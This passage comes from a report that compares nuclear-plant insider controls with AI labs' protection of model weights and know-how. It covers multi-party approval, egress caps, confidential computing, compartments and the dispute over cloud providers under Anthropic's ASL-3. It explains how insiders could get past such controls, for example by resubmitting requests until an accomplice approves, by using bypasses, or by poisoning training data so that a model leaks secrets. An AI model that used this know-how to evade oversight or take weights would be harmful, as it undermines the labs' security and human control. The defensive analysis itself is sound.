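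In 2011 NRC staff proposed a fuller rule requiring two "authorized and qualified" people to be present for tasks such as taking inventory and sealing containers. A qualified person had to know enough to tell whether the other had followed the procedure. The companies objected to the proposal. By Lyman's account, the staff put the cost at $165,000 for the three facilities with the most dangerous material, one of them still under construction, and about $550,000 for eight others.

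The commissioners sent the proposal back in May 2013. Macfarlane called the rule useful, mainly against insiders, in *Comments accompanying Chairman Macfarlane's vote on COMSECY-12-0026*. She voted against publishing it because the staff had treated it as a change to record-keeping and skipped the analysis that the NRC requires before it imposes new procedures. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki doubted that the rule was justified without an analysis of its security benefit. Doane (2018) recounts in *Draft Final Rule* that the staff then removed the provision to avoid delaying the rest of the package. The NRC later announced in *Amendments to Material Control and Accounting Regulations* that it was abandoning the package as well.

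The Department of Energy has had a two-person rule for nuclear material for decades. As Macfarlane quoted it in 2013, both people must have an unobstructed view of each other or of the material, and must be able to detect unauthorized acts. In August, the department's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight older security orders. It is meant to move from "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" to plans based on each site's risks, so two-person arrangements for material may come to depend more on the individual site. The order on nuclear explosives, issued the same day, keeps the two-person concept mandatory.

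Power reactors don't use the two-person rule in normal conditions, and the 2011 proposal didn't cover them. Nobody could carry off a fuel assembly unnoticed, but that protects only against theft, not sabotage. Against sabotage, the NRC guide relies on vetting, random armed patrols of important equipment, and operators who know the signs of tampering, such as a valve in the wrong position. Doel 4's operator adopted a version of the two-person rule only after the sabotage there.

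### The chance of a hostile pair

The two-person rule rests on the assumption that two hostile insiders will not be paired. Lyman accepts that the rule cannot fully protect against a conspiracy, but he thinks it hinders small groups.

The illustrative rate used for a single insider, 1 in 1,000, also gives the chance that a group contains two or more. The calculation starts from certainty and subtracts the chance that nobody is hostile and the chance that exactly one person is:

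1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Among 1,000 people, the chance of no hostile insider is 36.8 percent, the chance of exactly one is also 36.8 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 26 percent.

| People with access | At least one hostile | Two or more hostile, by chance | A hostile person wins over a colleague (1 in 10 succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% | 0.1% |
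| 20 | 2.0% | 0.019% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 9.5% |

Shortening an access list reduces the risk from colluding pairs much more than the risk from single insiders. Cutting access from 100 people to 10 lowers the chance of one hostile insider about tenfold and the chance of two about a hundredfold.

Taken alone, the 26 percent figure greatly overstates the danger. Two hostile employees in a company of 1,000 may never learn about each other, and each would take a serious risk by asking around. They might also work for different governments or want different things. Even if they cooperate, one of them has to be the person who approves the other's request. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 999 employees, the chance of picking the accomplice is about 0.1 percent.

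Random choice protects less if the insider can keep trying. Someone who makes five requests a day for 250 working days has about a 71 percent chance of being assigned the accomplice at least once. An insider who can see the approver's name before filling in the details, or cancel and resubmit without anyone asking why, could wait until the accomplice comes up. A lab can prevent this by hiding the approver's name and reviewing cancelled requests. The protection is also lost if employees pick their own approvers, as programmers often do for code reviews.

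For short lists the chance figure is too low, because one hostile person can make a colleague take part. In the table's last column, each hostile insider has a 1 in 10 chance of bribing, blackmailing or deceiving a colleague. This rate, like the other, is invented. Among ten people, recruitment at that rate is about 22 times as likely as coincidence to produce a successful pair, but among 1,000 it is less likely than coincidence to do so. A lab that has cut its list to 20 should therefore worry mainly about recruitment. The Northern Ireland bank robbers needed no dishonest keyholder because they took hostages.

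An insider can probably deceive a colleague more easily than recruit one. The NSA told Congress in a 2014 memo that a civilian colleague had typed a password into Edward Snowden's computer at his request, and that Snowden had captured it without the colleague's knowledge. Snowden, who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, has denied tricking his co-workers. According to Lyman, the NSA committed to a two-person rule after the leak.

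### Planning for collusion

Rules for weapons-grade material add checks beyond the two-person rule. Under § 73.46, a team of at least two people without access to the storage and processing rooms must search everything that leaves them, including rubbish and tools. People leaving generally go through two separate searches. Two technicians who steal together therefore still have to get past staff outside their group. The list of dangerous jobs that FindLaw reproduces also covers collusion, in its test about an uncleared helper.

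A lab can borrow this idea without putting a third person on every request. It could choose someone from another department to approve a copy of the weights, as fuel facilities do for searches, because checking whether a transfer is on an agreed schedule takes no knowledge of the research. Section 73.46 also forbids any member of the security staff to control two redundant safeguards at once where that could disable the protection. Under an equivalent rule at a lab, no administrator would run both the approval system and the log of its decisions.

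### How AI labs ask for a second approval

Multi-party authorization is a software counterpart to the two-person rule, which relies on physical presence. The system refuses an action until somebody else approves it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest public description. An employee who needs model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Anthropic presents this partly as a defence against outsiders, since an attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs another person to agree.

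OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, an internal service through which staff request permissions. At the time, GPT-4 suggested a suitable role for each request, and a human could correct a bad suggestion. Some roles also required approval from several people. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that OpenAI used multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights and for infrastructure changes.

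Under the nuclear rule, a second technician watches the work from start to finish, whereas an approver in these systems reads a sentence or two about what a colleague intends to do, and the colleague then works unobserved until the permission expires. If Renata's justification is "debugging a loading error", the approver can judge whether that is plausible but won't know whether she also made a copy. For a few actions, a lab could get closer to the nuclear rule by having the approver authorize one exact operation, including the file and destination, and having the system refuse anything else.

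Code changes come closer to the nuclear rule, because the reviewer can read the whole change before it takes effect. For the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team to own the critical parts. Ownership means that the reviewers can recognise a wrong step, but it also lets someone recruiting insiders identify the few people to approach. If two members of a six-person team are colluding and one submits a change, a reviewer chosen at random from the other five has a one in five chance of being the accomplice.

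Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files and for minor updates that a person has already approved. This saves time on low-risk changes, but Claude would be a poor substitute for a second human reviewer on critical code, especially if it also wrote the change.

Any such system also needs an emergency bypass, for example for a failure at night when no approver is awake. An insider would presumably look for such bypasses first. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the improvements it still had to make.

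### The cost of 1,500 approvals a day

Suppose a lab applied multi-party authorization to everything its researchers do with a model. With 300 researchers making five requests a day, and two minutes of an approver's time for each, the bill is

300 × 5 × 2 = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours a day.

That is the full working day of about six people, or ten minutes a day for each researcher if they share it equally, which doesn't sound prohibitive. Google's engineers spent about three hours a week reviewing one another's code, according to a 2018 study led by Caitlin Sadowski. But reviewing code improves it and teaches the reviewer something, whereas a request to run the fourth experiment of the afternoon contains almost nothing to read. If each request also takes 20 minutes to be answered, researchers would wait a total of 500 hours a day, though they would spend some of that time on other work.

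An approver who clicks "yes" after ten seconds cuts the 50 hours to about four, usually without any harm. The lab handles 375,000 requests a year. If a single hostile insider makes ten of them, an approver who handles five a day would see a hostile request about once in 30 years. Nobody stays alert for that long, and approvers who delay their colleagues' work will get complaints.

Careless approval matters more than collusion. At the illustrative rate, a random approver has a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile. If approvers accept one request in five without reading it, a lone insider's request has a 20 percent chance of getting through that way, which is 200 times the chance that the approver is hostile.

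### How carefully second reviewers check

No AI lab has published how often its approvers refuse requests or how long they spend on each one. Evidence from other fields suggests that a second check is often weaker than it looks.

The closest comparison comes from nuclear weapons. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing they carried dummy warheads. Several teams, one after another, skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. These crews worked under some of the strictest two-person rules in the world, and they missed the mistake even though nobody was trying to deceive them, as an insider would.

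Hospitals have better measurements of how well second-person checks work. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook's team watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give about 5,000 doses of medicine, most of which required a check by a second nurse. The second nurse nearly always took part, but worked independently in only about 1 percent of cases. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had already shared the answer. These dependent checks made little difference to the number of errors. An approver who reads only the requester's own justification depends on the requester in much the same way.

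Rare targets make the problem worse. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Hostile requests at a lab would be far rarer than one in a hundred.

Careful reviewers can also miss flaws. In 2013 a team led by Anne Edmundson hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws, and none found all seven. Those flaws were ordinary mistakes, but someone sabotaging a training run would hide the change in code that a reviewer expects to be hard to follow.

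None of these studies measured deterrence. An insider doesn't know which approver will read the request, and even a careless approval leaves a second name in the log. The rule may therefore discourage some people whom it would not have caught. A lab can also test its approvers by sending them fake requests they should refuse. This measures their error rate and means they see bad requests more often.

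### Which lab actions suit the rule

The nuclear two-person rule works best on tasks that are infrequent and have a written procedure. Actions at a large lab sort roughly as follows by those two features, though the frequencies are guesses.

| Action | Frequency | What a second person can check | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a new location | Rare | Whether the transfer is planned and the destination approved | Good |
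| Giving someone access to weights | Weekly | Whether the person's project needs it, and for how long | Good |
| Switching off logging, or changing the approval system | Rare | Whether there is an agreed reason | Good, with an approver from another team |
| Changing code that trains or serves a major model | Daily | The whole change, though hidden sabotage may pass | Partial |
| Running experiments on a model | Many times a day | Very little | Poor |
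| Reading documents and talking to colleagues | Constant | Nothing | None |

The actions in the top rows are the ones that could lose the whole asset at once, and protecting them takes little staff time. If the 20 people whom RAND's benchmark would allow to copy weights each made one request a week, the lab would handle four requests per working day. Approvers could spend half an hour on each, including a phone call to the requester, and use only two hours of staff time a day.

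Code is a harder case, because the lab needs code review but can't fully trust it. Extra reviewers make most sense for the small part of the code that controls what data a model learns from, what behaviour is rewarded and who can switch off a safeguard. Minor changes, such as a dashboard's colour, don't need two more reviewers.

For daily experiments, a lab would do better to approve each project than each run. If its 300 researchers work in teams of ten, a 20-minute approval for each team every month would take ten hours a month, while approving each run would take 50 hours a day. In 20 minutes, an approver can ask why a team needs the full weights when a smaller model would do. After that, the lab has to rely on its logs and the limits in its tools to stop or catch anyone who goes beyond the approved work.

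## Limiting who can enter vital areas, and who can reach weights

Nuclear plants limit access with physical barriers, much as AI labs build limits into their tools. Plant owners identify the equipment a saboteur would have to destroy to cause a disaster, keep it behind locked doors, and admit only the people who work on it.

### How a plant draws its vital areas

The planning starts with target sets. In 2006, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed defining a target set as a combination of equipment and operator actions whose joint loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core, barring extraordinary action by the operators. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one to stay cool. Destroying one pump would not damage the core, so the target set contains both, along with anything else the operators could use instead. A plant has many target sets, and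 one pump may belong to several.

Under § 73.55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, each plant must document how it identified its target sets, consider cyber attacks in identifying them, and check whether later equipment changes affect them. If any equipment in a target set lies outside the vital areas, which sit behind two barriers, the plant must list it and account for it in its defence plan. Plants must also keep unoccupied vital areas locked and alarmed.

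The guards only have to protect enough of each target set to keep the core cool. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), the NRC held 136 inspections with mock attacks through 2010, typically with three attacks each. The attackers destroyed a complete target set ten times, or in about one attack in 40. They came from outside, so the results are weak evidence about what a lone employee could do.

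The NRC's June proposal would let plants concentrate on "achievable" target sets. These are the sets that the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy, and whose loss the operators could not compensate for in time to prevent a dangerous release.

### The monthly entry list

Even after passing a background check, people may enter a vital area unescorted in normal conditions only if they are on the plant's access list for that area. Under 10 CFR 73.56(j), the list may include only people with a continuing need to enter the area for their work. The manager who directs their work there must approve them, and the plant must update and re-approve the list at least every 31 days. A mechanic who moves to a job elsewhere on the site therefore keeps unnecessary access for a month at most, and for about two weeks on average.

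It makes sense for a mechanic's manager to approve his access, because the manager knows whether the mechanic still has work to do on the pumps, while the official who reviews background checks knows only whether he is trustworthy.

The NRC proposal would let plants that join a government monitoring program such as Rap Back go longer between re-approvals. The reasoning is hard to follow, because an alert about an arrest doesn't show that someone has changed jobs. The proposal would also turn much of the detail in § 73.55 on access to different areas into voluntary guidance.

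Entry lists suit the insider problem because they accept that a plant needs a large workforce inside the fence. Suppose 1,000 people work there, and a target set consists of three pumps in three vital areas, each with 100 people on its list. If the lists had nothing to do with one another, only about one person would be on all three:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

Real lists overlap much more, because the same operators make rounds everywhere. If 40 people are on all three lists, the plant has 40 potential lone saboteurs for that target set instead of 1,000. At the illustrative rate of one hostile person in 1,000, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 4 percent, compared with 63 percent for the whole workforce. A plant could lower that chance further by assigning different crews to the different pumps, which reduces the number of people on all three lists without shortening any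 of them.

### One copy is enough for a thief

Each extra copy of a model's weights makes theft easier, because a thief needs only one. Spare pumps have the opposite effect on sabotage at a nuclear plant, because a saboteur has to destroy every item in a target set. If each copy of the weights had an independent 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 3 percent for a lab with three copies and 18 percent for a lab with 20.

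Labs should therefore keep few copies of their weights, on few systems. The earlier RAND study of weights recommends storing them only on servers, never on laptops, from SL2 upwards. But it lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public services and installations on other organisations' premises. A popular model runs on many machines at once, so a lab that sells access to its models can't keep only one copy.

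A lab can build its own target set by making theft require several things at once. A thief might need permission to read the weights file, the key that decrypts it and a network route out of the data centre. If a different team controls each of these, nobody on one team can steal the weights alone. As at the reactor, the measure to watch is how much access overlaps, because a single administrator with control over all three would remove that protection.

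### Using a model without being able to copy it

The reactor's entry list protects a vital area by keeping out people who have no work there. Most researchers at a lab do need to work with the models, so the lab has to separate permission to use a model from access to its weights. The table sorts common research tasks by the kind of access they require.

| Task | What it needs | Can a researcher do it without being able to take a copy? |
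|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model answers | Only the answers | Yes, through an ordinary interface |
| Fine-tuning a model | A training job that reads and rewrites the weights | Yes; the researcher submits data and settings, and the new version stays on the protected system |
| Studying a model's inner workings | Code that reads the model's internal signals | Yes, if the analysis runs next to the model |
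| Making a model run faster | Real weights for accuracy checks; random numbers in a file of the same size for most speed tests | Mostly |
| Finding out why a training run is failing | A look at some of the actual values, often urgently | Usually, with brief and closely logged access |
| Moving a model to another data centre | The whole file | No, but an automated service can make the copy |

In most rows of the table, a program needs the raw weights but the person running it does not. RAND's SL3 benchmark reflects this by allowing up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights but only 20 to copy them. The table is a judgment about typical work, and some experiments will not fit the tools a lab provides, which slows research.

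A dishonest researcher who can run their own code next to the weights could still write a program that reads the file and passes off pieces of it as results. An interface that offers only fixed operations, such as "fine-tune on this data", would prevent that, but researchers often need to write their own code. When they do, the lab has to limit what that code can output.

### Encrypting weights while a model runs

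Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk, but a computer has to decrypt it before using it, and an administrator of that computer could read it then. Confidential computing, a feature of recent processors and AI chips, is meant to close this gap. It works roughly like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, so that disks and backups hold only scrambled data.
2. When a server starts, its processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip.
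3. A separate key service compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key to that chip.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the server's own administrators cannot read.

An administrator who copies the disk or the memory gets nothing useful. This would move many cluster administrators from "alone" to "help" in the earlier table of lab roles.

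Even with encrypted computing, anyone who can add a program to the approved list can approve one that leaks the weights, and anyone who runs the key service may be able to release the key. Changes to the list or the key service should need a second person's approval. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to extract secret keys from the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. Encrypted computing therefore protects much better against someone who logs in remotely than against a technician at the machine.

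### Egress limits and their arithmetic

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It slows theft because weights, like uranium, have to be taken in large quantities. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and each account may take out 1 gigabyte a day. Someone with one account would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years, to remove the file. Twenty people working together, or one person controlling 20 accounts, would need 100 days.

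A limit on each account gets weaker as the number of accounts grows, so the lab also needs a limit on the total. The last column adds a cap of 10 gigabytes a day for all accounts combined.

| Accounts taking part | Days to remove 2 terabytes, 1 GB per account | Days with a 10 GB total cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 10 | 200 |

The total cap has to cover accounts used by software and by AI agents working for staff, because these are the easiest accounts to multiply. The lab should base the cap on the smallest useful version of the model. Engineers often store weights at lower precision, which can shrink the file to a quarter of its size. A thief acting alone would then need 500 days to copy it, or 50 days if limited only by the total cap.

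If the system checks only daily limits, an insider can take 1 gigabyte every working day without setting off an alert, much as Smirnov kept his thefts at Luch below the expected losses. After a year, that insider would have 250 gigabytes, an eighth of the file. A running total for each person and another for each model would reveal the pattern within weeks.

Honest researchers could do much of their work within limits like these. If a graph takes up 100 kilobytes, 1 gigabyte is enough for 10,000 of them. People who study a model's inner workings need far more data. If a model has 10,000 internal signals at one layer, each stored in 2 bytes, recording them takes 20 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) the model reads, or 20 gigabytes for a million tokens. This analysis has to run inside the protected system, and only its conclusions should leave.

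A public model that writes a trillion tokens a day sends its users about 4 terabytes of text at 4 bytes a token, twice the size of its own weights. Any daily cap on total outbound data that allowed this traffic would also be high enough to allow theft of the weights. The lab therefore has to make sure that only the model's answers can leave, and check that they look like answers.

The text a model produces is also valuable. At 4 bytes per token, 1 gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, which might be enough to train a cheaper imitation of the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this copying, called model extraction, among the attacks on a lab's know-how. For a model that lacks safeguards or isn't yet public, a lab may want a much lower limit on answers than the size of the weights suggests.

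The nearest nuclear equivalent to an egress limit is a thick wall, which delays intruders until the guards arrive. The delay helps only if it lasts longer than it takes to notice and respond. Google found some of Ding's uploads 19 months after he made them. Under the 200-day cap in the table, a lab that slow would lose its weights about a year before it noticed. A lab that reviews its outgoing data every week would have more than 20 chances to notice before the weights were gone. An egress limit also delays people with valid credentials, which a locked door does not, so it is one of the few delay measures that work on insiders.

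### Why know-how does not fit behind one door

These limits depend on the weights being a large file in a known place, and algorithmic insights aren't stored that way. In their July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who developed it, and that each form needs different protection. Some of the code will be on researchers' own machines, the kind of storage that the rule about keeping weights on servers was meant to prevent.

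Of the study's 44 attack routes, 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The other six are new:

- coaxing information out of staff in conversation
- learning it from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- doing the same from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives insights away

Most of these methods would not work on a 2-terabyte file, because a file can't be overheard. Five of the six need no access to the lab's computers.

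The ranking of threats is based on the opinions of 20 specialists in AI and security, not on counts of real thefts. RAND consulted them in writing and at a workshop in May 2025. They considered human sources the most serious category, especially employees who let something slip in talks or social conversation. They also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and contacting former staff.

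The study's main answer is compartmentalization, or dividing know-how into separate areas and giving people access only to the ones they need. This resembles the nuclear entry list, except that it restricts access to ideas rather than physical areas. The five insight security levels divide know-how increasingly strictly. The study illustrates them with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to find out how another team's secret recipe depends on it.

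| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What an attacker who controls her account gets |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| 1 | She reads it in the other team's files | The recipe and every other team's files |
| 2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| 3 | A cleared researcher writes a version without the sensitive details, and a system logs the transfer and raises an alert | Her own area's work and that version |
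| 4 | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark unique to her; each area has its own encryption keys | The same, and investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| 5 | An administrative office passes on her request, and two people carry the answer between sealed buildings | The same, and Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe |

The example favours compartments because the attacker is in the wrong one. A hostile member of the recipe team knows the recipe at every level. For level 4, the study makes a more modest and more believable claim, that no single insider should be able to get a complete set of a lab's insights.

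Restricting which ideas each researcher can learn limits how much a hostile insider can steal. As a rough example, suppose a lab has ten valuable ideas and 1,000 researchers, one of them hostile. If every researcher can learn all ten ideas, the lab may lose them all. If it divides the researchers into ten groups of 100, each with access to one idea, it may lose only one. This doesn't help protect ideas that everyone needs, such as the basic design of the model they all work on.

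Compartments are also the only measure in this chain that limits what a researcher remembers when she leaves, because she can't repeat what she never learned. Egress limits have no effect on her memory.

AI tools can undo the separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. To prevent this, a lab would have to limit the assistant to the permissions of the person using it. The study's level 4 bans coding assistants that run on outside systems.

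How much of this is worthwhile depends partly on how long an idea stays valuable. The study cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a secret that halves the computing power a lab needs is worth about eight months of the field's general progress, and rivals may find it themselves before then. But unlike stolen weights, which belong to one model that becomes outdated, a good method can be applied to every later model the thief builds.

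A lab that protects its insights also needs to protect its weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. The study treats its five levels as additions to weight protection. A lab can still aim for different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The experts agreed on compartments and on the basic measures at levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Several cybersecurity specialists thought these unnecessary, but most of the people with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against a state.

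### What labs have built by late 2026

Public descriptions are incomplete, and most come from the companies. Anthropic has said the most about egress limits. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described "preliminary" controls on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and said it expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being detected. It has not published the limits or the size of its models, so outsiders cannot do the division above with real numbers.

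OpenAI said in 2024 that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had since moved some of its technology onto offline computers, installed fingerprint scanners and begun blocking connections by default. During work on its o1 model, OpenAI applied compartmentalization to conversation as well as files, allowing only staff admitted to the project to discuss it in shared offices.

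Encrypted computing seems less advanced. In 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips that keep weights encrypted until the chip loads them, and in 2025 Anthropic published research on designing such systems. Nvidia's leading chips already support the technique. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that all its most capable models now run this way.

Practice probably lags furthest on know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 as mostly extensions of ordinary company security, and think leading developers may already meet many of the requirements. But need-to-know sharing begins at level 2. If Reuters' sources were right about how much anyone with access to OpenAI's shared repository could read, that repository was at about level 1. The separate repositories that OpenAI says hold its most sensitive work would rank higher, depending on how strictly the company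 limits who can open them.

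## Cloud staff, contractors and partners as insiders

Many of the people who can reach a lab's models work for other companies, as do many of the people inside a reactor's fence. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR § 73.56), a contractor or vendor may do some or all of the screening for reactor access, but only the plant's owner, which holds the licence, may grant unescorted access. The owner also remains responsible for maintaining, refusing or withdrawing that access. The contractor's screening reviewers must go through the vetting too.

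Suppose Renata worked for a software firm that the plant had hired. The firm could contact her references and past employers, but the plant would decide whether to let her in, and it would answer to the NRC if the firm had done the checks badly.

This arrangement suits an industry in which contractors come to the owner's site. But an AI lab often sends its most valuable asset to the contractor's buildings, where the contractor decides who comes in.

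### Who outside a lab can reach its models

The table infers each group's access from the work it does, so individual contracts will differ.

| Group | What the work needs | Who employs and vets them | What the lab can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrators | Control of the machines and storage services; no need to read customers' files | The cloud provider | Whatever logs the provider shares |
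| Data-centre technicians | Physical access to servers and disks | The provider or its subcontractor | That a machine went offline, but not who touched it |
| Chip and server vendors | Repairs, diagnostics and updates to built-in software | The vendor | Whether the software has a valid signature |
| Companies that host the model for customers | A working copy of the weights on their systems | The host | Usage figures and whatever the contract requires |
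| Government deployments | A working copy, sometimes on an isolated network | The government or its cleared contractors | Very little, unless the lab has cleared staff there |
| Outside evaluators | Use of the model, often with safeguards reduced | The evaluator | Queries sent through the lab's interface, but not the evaluator's own systems |
| Data-labelling and staffing firms | A chat window or a page for rating answers | The vendor | Every exchange, if logging is on |

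The last two groups rarely need weights, so the main risk from them is misuse or a leak of unreleased models. The others work on or near machines that hold weights, though most of them have no reason to open the file. Together, a technician who can remove a server but not log in to it and an administrator who can log in remotely could do more than either could alone. A fuel facility has to consider such combinations when it lists its dangerous jobs, but a lab can't do this for a host's staff because it doesn't know who they are.

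### Where the weights are

Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In November 2025, on the day Microsoft joined the other two, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He inferred from the list of regions where customers could use Claude that the model's weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to each provider. Anthropic has not published a list of locations. That same month, it announced that it would build its own data centres with Fluidstack.

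Google runs its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, so the cloud staff and the lab's staff work for the same company. But in 2025 it also began offering Gemini on machines installed on customers' premises, including ones with no internet connection, and the customers' staff have physical access to that hardware.

OpenAI long relied on Microsoft for computing power, and by the end of 2025 it had also signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. The contracts don't show which sites hold model weights. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so some of its staff may be entitled to work with the weights.

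None of the three labs has published how many people at other companies can access the machines that hold its best models. The number probably grows with each new site. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report, Anthropic expects weight security to get harder partly because new computing capacity is coming online at several providers, some with better security than others.

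### Whether a cloud provider can be a corporate spy

Habryka's post argued that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy. His argument ran as follows.

1. Anthropic promised that models under its ASL-3 standard would be highly protected against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, and their data centres hold the weights of models that the standard covers.
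3. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access. It could alter entry logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.
5. None of the policy's exclusions covers such a team.
6. Anthropic was therefore not protected against a kind of attacker that it had promised to resist.

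The second step is a fairly safe inference, because a cloud can't serve a model without its weights. Habryka based the fourth step partly on an Anthropic paper about the measures data centres would need to protect weights from people with physical access. He thought most of those measures were not yet standard.

One commenter disputed the third and fourth steps, arguing that physical access to a machine is not the same as access to the data on it. The commenter said Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had checked the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of success. The attack on Intel and AMD processors that researchers demonstrated in October 2025 supports his general point, though it doesn't show that the same method works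 on Amazon's servers.

The fifth step caused most of the argument. Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders" covered people with access to "systems that process model weights". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first answered that the company applied the same ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, he later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the complaint. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also said the scenario was out of scope. These answers are compatible if Anthropic uses the same controls everywhere but doesn't promise that they would stop a host's own staff.

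Anthropic's position depends on who counts as an insider, and both possible readings cause it trouble.

- **Anyone who can reach the machines.** Under this reading, the exclusion covers the provider's staff, so there is no breach. But Habryka estimated that it would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, where readers he asked had expected 50 to 100.
- **Anyone authorized to access the weights.** This keeps the exclusion small. But a data-centre manager without that permission is then no insider, and a team acting for the manager's company is a corporate espionage team, which the policy promised to resist.

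Karnofsky initially defended a broad reading and cited a US government definition of insider threats. He later wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to weights, and that he did not know why the policy used different words. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and guessed that people without it would find the weights hard to steal, though he was not confident.

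At an illustrative rate of 1 hostile person in 1,000, the chance of at least one is 5 to 10 percent in a group of 50 to 100 people and 86 to 95 percent in a group of 2,000 to 3,000.

### Whether a host would steal

Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had a motive to steal. He knew of no teams at them whose job was to steal from partners, and he did not expect executives to approve a theft until AI was far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, pointed out that a theft would probably be a felony and that Microsoft would lose far more if caught than it could gain.

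Habryka agreed that the theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the theft to Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud, which the company committed although it had less to gain.

He also described conditions under which the theft might be profitable. Suppose 30 percent of a company's share price depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft is profitable if getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of that value. This calculation leaves out the prospect of prison, which an executive might weigh more heavily than the share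 price.

Karnofsky's better argument was that ASL-3 was meant to keep dangerous models from individual terrorists and small groups, and a theft by Microsoft would not give them one. That is a reasonable answer to a plot by executives. It works less well for a technician who steals weights for money, because the technician may sell them to anyone or post them online. The dispute concentrated on executives, although a technician is the more likely thief. A technician acting alone would have less access than a team with an executive's backing, but would not need anyone's approval to try.

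A reactor contractor with unescorted access falls under the internal threat in the design basis threat, so the plant must be prepared to defend against that person. Under ASL-3, by contrast, classifying a cloud provider's employee as an insider could remove that person from the threats Anthropic had to defend against.

Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text, but the 2026 rewrite did not settle the question. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report still puts corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out of scope. It adds that no leading AI developer, including Anthropic, can currently stop such insiders or states with new attack methods.

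Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests, in its recommendations for the whole industry, that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. That would include any cloud provider that joined. This might be sensible for theft ordered by executives, but a safety agreement between companies does not make an underpaid technician less likely to steal the weights.

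### Incidents at vendors and contractors

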